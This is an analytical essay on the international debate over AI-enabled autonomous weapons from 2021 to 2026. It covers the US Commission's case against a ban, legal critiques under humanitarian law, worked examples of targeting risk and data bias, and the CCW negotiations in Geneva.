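The Commission opposed a global ban on AI-enabled and autonomous weapons for three reasons. States had not agreed on a definition, and one broad enough to be clear might cover weapons the United States already had. Verifying compliance would require inspecting the code in other countries' weapons, which governments would refuse to allow. A ban would also work against American interests, because Russia and China would probably break their commitments while the United States and its allies kept theirs, and allies that joined without the United States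 would find it harder to fight alongside American forces.

The definitional problem is real, but it results partly from the deadlock in Geneva, and the Pentagon has run its own policy on a definition since 2012. Verification is the stronger objection. But the Commission argued that nuclear pledges could be stabilising although nobody could verify them, because each country would have less reason to automate its launch systems if it believed its rivals had not. The Commission could reply that automating a nuclear launch is dangerous for the country that does it, whereas secretly keeping autonomous drones might win a battle. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that the importance of verification depends on how tempting it is to cheat, which differs from one weapon to another.

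These are also arguments against a complete ban, and many governments in Geneva wanted a narrower treaty that would keep the weapons under human control. The Commission did leave room for rules on specific technologies once someone could verify compliance. It recommended research into tamper-proof records of a weapon's actions, which foreign inspectors might spot-check.

In the meantime, the Commission wanted the United States and its allies to write international standards of practice for developing, testing and using these weapons, building on the Group's eleven guiding principles and the Pentagon's five. Allies could probably agree on such standards fairly quickly, but the standards would do little about the Russian and Chinese weapons the Commission feared most.

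### Davison and Horowitz's reply

Davison and Horowitz, responding in Just Security on 26 March 2021, accepted the Commission's warning about escalation but argued that it did not go far enough, because the malfunctions, untested interactions and speed that could start a war by accident also make a weapon unpredictable for nearby civilians.

Davison and Horowitz argued that machine learning makes it even harder for the user to know what the weapon will strike, because even the developers may be unable to explain how the software reaches its results. The user then has little basis for judging when the software will fail, yet IHL requires the user to judge each attack in its particular circumstances. They therefore called for strict limits on the types of autonomous weapon and the situations in which armed forces use them, and for human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off.

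Davison and Horowitz used essentially the Pentagon's own definition of autonomous weapons, so Wood's complaint that critics define the term too broadly does not apply to them.

### A two-hour search

In a hypothetical case, enemy rocket launchers mounted on trucks are shelling a town. A commander has a munition that uses machine learning to recognise such launchers. The commander can send it to search an area of six kilometres by five for two hours. The area is mostly farmland, with a village and a main road. The munition has no radio link, so after launch it will dive on the first vehicle that matches.

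At launch, the commander knows the area's boundaries, the time limit, the warhead size, the target type and how the software performed in tests, but not which vehicle the munition will hit, whether that vehicle will be in an empty field or outside a school, or who will be next to it.

Proportionality still requires an estimate of civilian harm before launch. Suppose the commander's staff expect a strike in the fields to kill 0.1 civilians on average and a strike in the village to kill six. They think one in ten likely launcher positions is in the village. The expected toll across the whole area is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 6, or 0.69 deaths. A commander might accept that to stop a launcher from shelling a town.

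But 0.69 is only an average. The expected toll of a strike is 0.1 in the fields and six in the village, and the commander might well refuse to fire on a launcher parked in the village. Launching on the basis of the average means approving that strike in advance without considering it separately. The obvious remedy is to exclude the village from the search area, which lowers the expected toll to 0.1 and reduces the chance of finding a launcher by only about a tenth. If the commander can't do that, the launch has to be justifiable for the village strike too.

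Civilian traffic on the road raises a problem of distinction and precautions. Suppose the software mistook one civilian truck in 200 for a launcher in tests. If 100 trucks pass beneath the munition during the search, and it finds no real launcher first, the chance that it attacks a civilian truck is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 per cent. If only ten trucks pass at night, the chance is about 5 per cent. An error rate that looks excellent in tests can be unacceptable over a busy road, and the length of the search matters as much as its area.

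Davison and Horowitz's point about machine learning also applies most strongly here. The one-in-200 figure comes from the test data. If farmers in this area carry irrigation pipes that look like launch tubes, the real rate might be one in 50. The daytime risk would then be about 87 per cent, and the commander would have no way of knowing that.

### The Commission's best answer

The Commission answered much of this well by arguing that the amount of human involvement should depend on the surroundings. A weapon that spends a long time over a city, where things change quickly, may need a person to authorise its actions more often than one that spends as long underwater or in space. Designers should, where feasible and necessary, build in points where the weapon cannot continue until a person has reviewed its status. In the invented case, the munition might search the empty fields freely but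 need fresh approval before crossing the road.

The Commission also warned that requiring approval for every step could push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons. Civilians in the fields may be safer with the munition if the alternative is a barrage of unguided rockets.

Approval during a flight needs a radio link, but armies want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam that link. A munition that stops whenever it loses contact is safer but much less useful, so there will be pressure to drop the checkpoints in the most confused battles. The supervision that Davison and Horowitz demand also needs a link, though their other limits, on the place and type of target, would still work without one.

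The two sides were closer on the weapons themselves than the dispute over a treaty suggests. Davison and Horowitz noted that the Commission itself wanted greater human control where more civilians are present. The Commission would leave the details largely to each country's armed forces, whereas the ICRC had sought internationally agreed limits since 2015, in the form of new rules, policy standards or best practices. Davison and Horowitz also suggested, on ethical grounds, excluding weapons that target people directly, an exclusion the Commission did not offer. They did not answer the Commission's objection about verification, which remained the best argument against a binding treaty.

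### Irwin and Stone

Lucas Irwin's *One Thousand and One Talents*, published by Just Security on 7 April 2021, is about cyberattacks, research money and scientific talent. Irwin wanted the United States and its allies to pool their AI research budgets and recruit scientists together, and did not discuss autonomous weapons. The article appeared a month after the Commission's report but does not mention the Commission. Its closest link is a remark by the Commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, that China was on track to overtake the United States in research spending. Irwin took the remark from Joe Biden's election campaign and identified Schmidt as a former head of Google.

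Corin Stone's 2021 series on AI in the intelligence agencies covers their culture, budgets, purchasing, attitude to risk and oversight.

### The principles and the directive in late 2026

On 25 January 2023, the Pentagon replaced the 2012 directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the new version still requires commanders and operators to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The new directive also requires AI in these weapons to be consistent with the five principles, which gave the principles a firmer place in weapons policy than they had in 2020. Neither version bans any type of weapon, although Lawfare explained that many people inside and outside the department had misread the policy as a ban.

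On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

Noah Tan discussed the order in July in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan imagined a swarm of drones sent after a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose. Tan wanted the Pentagon to settle such cases.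 The munition in the invented case above is easier to classify, because "any launcher in this area" is hardly a particular group.

The five principles have received less attention. The department's announcement of them is now in a historical collection on its website, with a notice that some of the information may be outdated. The notice applies to the web page and does not withdraw the principles.

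The Pentagon has meanwhile started to reorganise its forces around autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operating capability. The command's approved mission includes building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Vincent's report mentions neither the directive nor the principles, though one would not expect to find them in a one-page list of deadlines.

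## Bias in targeting, the Sixth Review Conference and the war in Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

The munition in the two-hour search made mistakes because some civilian trucks look like rocket launchers. When the targets are people, the mistake may already be in the training data, because whoever labelled the data may have counted civilians as fighters. Andrea Farrés Jiménez wrote two articles about this problem, a year apart.

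### Men of military age

Just Security published the first article, which came out of a research internship at Erasmus University Rotterdam, on 27 August 2021. Its main example is the signature strike, an American drone strike in which the attackers do not know the target's identity and rely on patterns of behaviour. According to reports that Farrés Jiménez cites, it was enough for the target to be a "military-aged male" in a region where terrorists operated and to behave roughly as they did. She also cites a 2012 New York Times report that the US government counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence later proved him innocent.

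The first of these practices affects whom a force attacks, and the second affects how it records the dead. The second may do more damage when software is trained on the records, because the software has no other information about who the dead were.

Suppose a program flags men who drive between two villages at night, and over a year a force kills 100 of them, of whom 40 were fighters. Few of the strikes get a proper investigation, so under the counting rule analysts record 95 of the dead as combatants. Engineers then retrain the program on these records. It now gives similar men higher scores, which moves some of them above the threshold for an attack. The next year's strikes add more records of the same kind, so the program's measured accuracy stays at about 95 per cent regardless of how many of the dead were civilians.

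Farrés Jiménez warned of this loop in 2021 and described it more explicitly in the second article, which Just Security published on 23 August 2022. After a strike, data on the sex, age and status of the casualties can go back into the training set. She does not cite an army that has done this. The evidence is about people counting the dead, and the loop is an inference about what would happen if software learned from their counts. The inference is plausible because feeding results back into a model is an ordinary way to improve it.

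The law does not allow attackers to assume that men are combatants because of their sex. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, without reference to sex, and IHL prohibits adverse distinctions based on sex. It is also wrong to assume that women are civilians, because a woman who fights is a lawful target. Farrés Jiménez points out that the ICRC, in its updated commentary on the Third Geneva Convention, no longer assumes that women are non-combatants.

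Farrés Jiménez's remedies include more data on women, figures broken down by sex, more women in technical jobs, and gender advisers who help to design the software and interpret its output. Some of these would do little about the loop. In the example, a breakdown by sex would show that all 100 of the dead were men, which was already known, but not that sixty were civilians. Someone has to investigate the strikes and correct the labels. She also asks for accurate data, which is the hardest item on the list to supply.

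### The Syrian figures

The 2021 article also argued that the choice of weapon affects men and women differently. Its figures come from *Patterns of civilian and child deaths due to war-related violence in Syria* (Guha-Sapir, Schluter and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 143,630 violent deaths between March 2011 and December 2016. The Violation Documentation Center, a non-governmental organisation with field reporters across Syria, collected the records. The analysis leaves out government-controlled areas, where the data were poor.

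From these figures, Farrés Jiménez concluded that choosing aerial bombardment "will result in more civilian women than men being killed", because bombardment accounted for nearly 37 per cent of the women's deaths and 23 per cent of the men's. But the two percentages are of very different totals. The table gives the study's counts for adult civilians, and its last column is calculated from them.

| Cause of death | Men (share of all men killed) | Women (share of all women killed) | Women among the adults killed this way |
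|---|---|---|---|
| Air bombardment | 16,788 (23.0%) | 4,096 (36.9%) | 19.6% |
| Shelling | 19,216 (26.3%) | 4,189 (37.7%) | 17.9% |
| Shooting | 17,026 (23.3%) | 1,445 (13.0%) | 7.8% |
| Execution | 17,025 (23.3%) | 798 (7.2%) | 4.5% |
| All causes, including others | 72,940 | 11,112 | 13.2% |

Aerial bombardment killed about four men for every woman. It accounted for a larger share of women's deaths than of men's mainly because so few women died from other causes such as shooting and execution. Farrés Jiménez writes in the second article that men make up the highest proportion of casualties from explosive weapons, which fits the table and contradicts the first article.

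The data do support a weaker version of the claim. Women were about a fifth of the adult civilians who died in air attacks, but only about a thirteenth of those who died by shooting. The difference is larger for children, who were more than a quarter of all civilians killed from the air and less than a tenth of those shot. Bombing therefore did shift the harm towards women and children. But a commander could not use the study to estimate how many women would die if the force bombed a building instead of sending in soldiers with rifles. That would require the number of deaths per attack on similar targets, and the study counts deaths but not attacks.

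The totals also raise doubts about Farrés Jiménez's account of proportionality. A commander may count the lives of their own soldiers, who are mostly men, as part of the military advantage and weigh them against the lives of civilians, who she says are often disproportionately women. In the Syrian data, 87 per cent of the adult civilians killed were men. Protecting soldiers at the expense of civilians is still objectionable, but in a war like Syria's, most of the adult civilians harmed by it may be men.

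The same study would have supported her main argument much better. Of the 41,844 adult opposition fighters among the dead, all but six were men, so sex would be an excellent clue for a program looking for fighters. Yet of the 114,778 men in the data, 64 per cent were civilians. Among men who died in air attacks, the figure was 93 per cent, which is how often an air force would have been wrong if it had recorded each of them as a combatant. This shows how badly the counting rule can fail, but nobody should apply that error rate to signature strikes, because the Syrian government and its allies bombed towns far less selectively than the United States carries out drone strikes.

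### Reviewing the training data

In the 2022 article, Farrés Jiménez argued that states must examine AI tools and their training data when they review new weapons under Article 36. This is convincing for data that treat men as fighters, because a weapon that relies on such data may be unable to tell civilians from combatants. Reviewers have to consider that risk whether or not they are especially interested in gender.

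Farrés Jiménez wanted reviewers to go further and consider, for example, that women may suffer more from injuries that need long treatment, because in some places they have less access to health care. She acknowledged and regretted that neither Article 36 nor the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews mentions gender. But Article 36 requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon, and a weapon can harm women more in the long run without breaking any rule. This part of her argument works better as advice to governments than as an account of what the treaty already requires.

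A government might also reply that software that only recommends targets is not a weapon and needs no review. Farrés Jiménez would include such software in reviews because armies use it to collect and process targeting information. That seems right, because a man the software wrongly labels a fighter is in much the same danger whether a machine or a soldier fires.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the loop begins only after the first strikes and a review that ends before the weapon enters service would miss it. Reviewers would need to ask in advance how the force will classify the people it kills and who will check those classifications. They would also have to decide how much retraining makes the software a new weapon that needs a new review.

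### How the Group ended 2021

Delegates in Geneva were arguing about the same risk in the month the first article appeared. Bruun reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that Austria, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and others warned that targeting by algorithm could amplify social bias and make it harder to comply with the principle of distinction. Russia and the United States thought it premature to mention bias in the Group's recommendations. The American position is a little awkward, because the Pentagon had adopted a principle on minimising unintended bias in its own AI eighteen months earlier.

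The Group met for twenty days between August and December 2021, more than in any previous year, and was supposed to send recommendations to the Sixth Review Conference in mid-December. Its chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium, put together a paper from the delegations' proposals. One proposal, from France and Germany, was to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could distinguish the two in practice.

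Delegations came closer to agreement on a different version of the same two-tier approach. It would prohibit weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL, and regulate the rest according to how armed forces use them. The prohibition would add little, since using such weapons is already unlawful. Proposals that went beyond existing law, such as a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, did not win consensus. Neither did the ICRC's proposal to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether the ICRC's limit was legally feasible. The ICRC had endorsed legally binding rules in May, after previously leaving open what form new limits should take.

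Pecsteen suggested that the Review Conference adopt a political declaration first and give the Group a new mandate to work towards an instrument. India, Turkey and the United States considered the declaration premature in the form he proposed. The United States preferred a voluntary code of conduct. Russia opposed any new rules but could accept a non-binding manual or compendium of existing law.

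The talks ended on 8 December. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), the draft report still contained a two-track approach and a mandate to "negotiate an instrument" until the final day, when objectors had the substance removed. The final report made no recommendation about future work. Klare (2022), however, writes in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that Russia and other opponents blocked the Group from submitting any report. The campaign's account is more likely, because the campaign followed the talks closely and described the report the next day. Klare may have meant a report with substantive recommendations, which the Group failed to agree on.

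### The Sixth Review Conference

The conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021 and gave the Group ten more days in 2022, if funding was available. The Group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It could use the CCW's existing protocols as an example and also consider "other options". Supporters of a treaty could cite the mention of protocols, but the mandate did not require anyone to negotiate a treaty.

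Accounts of who was responsible differ. Human Rights Watch (2021) primarily blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for the outcome of the conference. Stop Killer Robots named the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia as responsible for the Group's failure nine days earlier. Klare singled out Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, so the two groups' agreement on three of the four countries is not independent confirmation.

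These lists don't show which government blocked more. Under consensus, one objection can block a proposal, so a state that dislikes it can keep quiet if it expects Russia to object anyway. The lists also group together governments with different aims. The United States wanted the Group to spend two years considering its code of conduct, which would have been a result of some kind, while Russia wanted no new norms. Russia therefore opposed new rules more thoroughly, though either government could have stopped a treaty alone.

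Supporters of a treaty also turned down the weaker options. The American code of conduct received little support. Portugal proposed a compendium explaining how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, which even Russia might have accepted, but other delegations answered that the problem was too urgent for stock-taking. At the Group's December session, Palestine and the Philippines had worried that a compendium would suggest existing law was sufficient. Their worry was reasonable, since Russia believed exactly that. Still, the conference ended with so little partly because each side disliked the other's second choices.

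Human Rights Watch says that a majority of countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, but it names only 40, and one of those, China, wanted to ban only the use of the weapons. The CCW had 125 parties at the time, so the majority depends on also counting the dozens of countries that endorsed the goal through regional groups or the Non-Aligned Movement, a large association of mostly developing states. A joint statement is weaker evidence than a government's own, because a member may accept it without intending to push for binding rules.

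At the close of the conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico said they were willing to seek a treaty outside the CCW, which some of the states in Lewis's middle camp had feared a year earlier. Klare mentions the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text, as it did with the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A majority could also start negotiations within the CCW. Jessica Thibodeau, a member of the US delegation from 2022 to 2025, explains in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* that the parties must hold a conference to negotiate a new protocol if a majority of them, and at least eighteen, agree to it. Adopting the protocol would still require consensus.

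Just Security appears to have published nothing on the Sixth Review Conference. Neither its AI archive nor its page on autonomous weapons lists an article about it. Farrés Jiménez published one article before the conference and one after, and neither mentions the Geneva talks.

### What the 2022 sessions produced

The ten days in 2022 produced no binding rules, no agreed definition and no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Thibodeau's account of how the Group worked at the time partly explains this. The Group met for two separate weeks a year. At the end of the second week, it kept only the wording nobody objected to, which was not legally binding, and the following year it began again under a new mandate.

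More meeting days would probably not have helped much, since the Group had failed to produce recommendations in 2021 with twice as many. In late 2023 the parties did fix one problem, the yearly restart, with a mandate that ran from 2024 to 2026. Under it, the Group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegations could now work on one text for three years without first agreeing whether it would become a treaty.

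### Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine ten weeks after the Review Conference. Just Security's AI archive lists five articles from 2022. Only Farrés Jiménez's second article is about weapons, and it does not mention Ukraine. The others are about NATO's strategic concept, digital authoritarianism, disinformation, and a UN counterterrorism meeting in India. The archive might omit articles about ordinary drones, but there is no sign that the site examined autonomous weapons in Ukraine during the first year of the war.

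Anyone who did would have had to separate autonomous weapons from remotely piloted drones and from drones that fly unattended for hundreds of kilometres to coordinates someone entered before launch, because a person chooses the target in both cases. Even knowing the model may not be enough, since some loitering munitions can work either on their own or under an operator's control.

A manufacturer's claim that its munition recognises tanks by itself is weak evidence that the munition selected targets by itself in combat. The company wants to sell the munition, and soldiers may not use the feature even if it works. Footage of a strike may not help either, because a tank blows up the same way whether a person or the munition selected it. Confirmation would require something like the munition's settings, data logs or reliable testimony from the crew.

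The archive contains no such confirmation for 2022, and later statements do not provide it. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) said that armed forces were "now" deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but that claim is about 2026 and comes from an organisation campaigning for a treaty. Activists quoted three months later in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflict zones, but not widely. If their use was that limited in late 2026, stories about autonomous drones fighting the war in 2022 warrant caution.

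The site's next article on military AI, published on 5 January 2023, was Laura Bruun's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult*, on investigating misconduct when armed forces use AI. The retraining example shows one reason such investigations are hard. The analysts followed the counting rule, the engineers used the records they received, and the commander relied on a program with a measured accuracy of 95 per cent. An investigator might find that sixty civilians had died although nobody had decided to kill a civilian. To work out who was responsible, the investigator would need the old training data and the software version used that day, and the armed forces might have kept neither.

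### Geneva in 2026

On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. About 100 countries then wanted binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without settling whether it would be legally binding.
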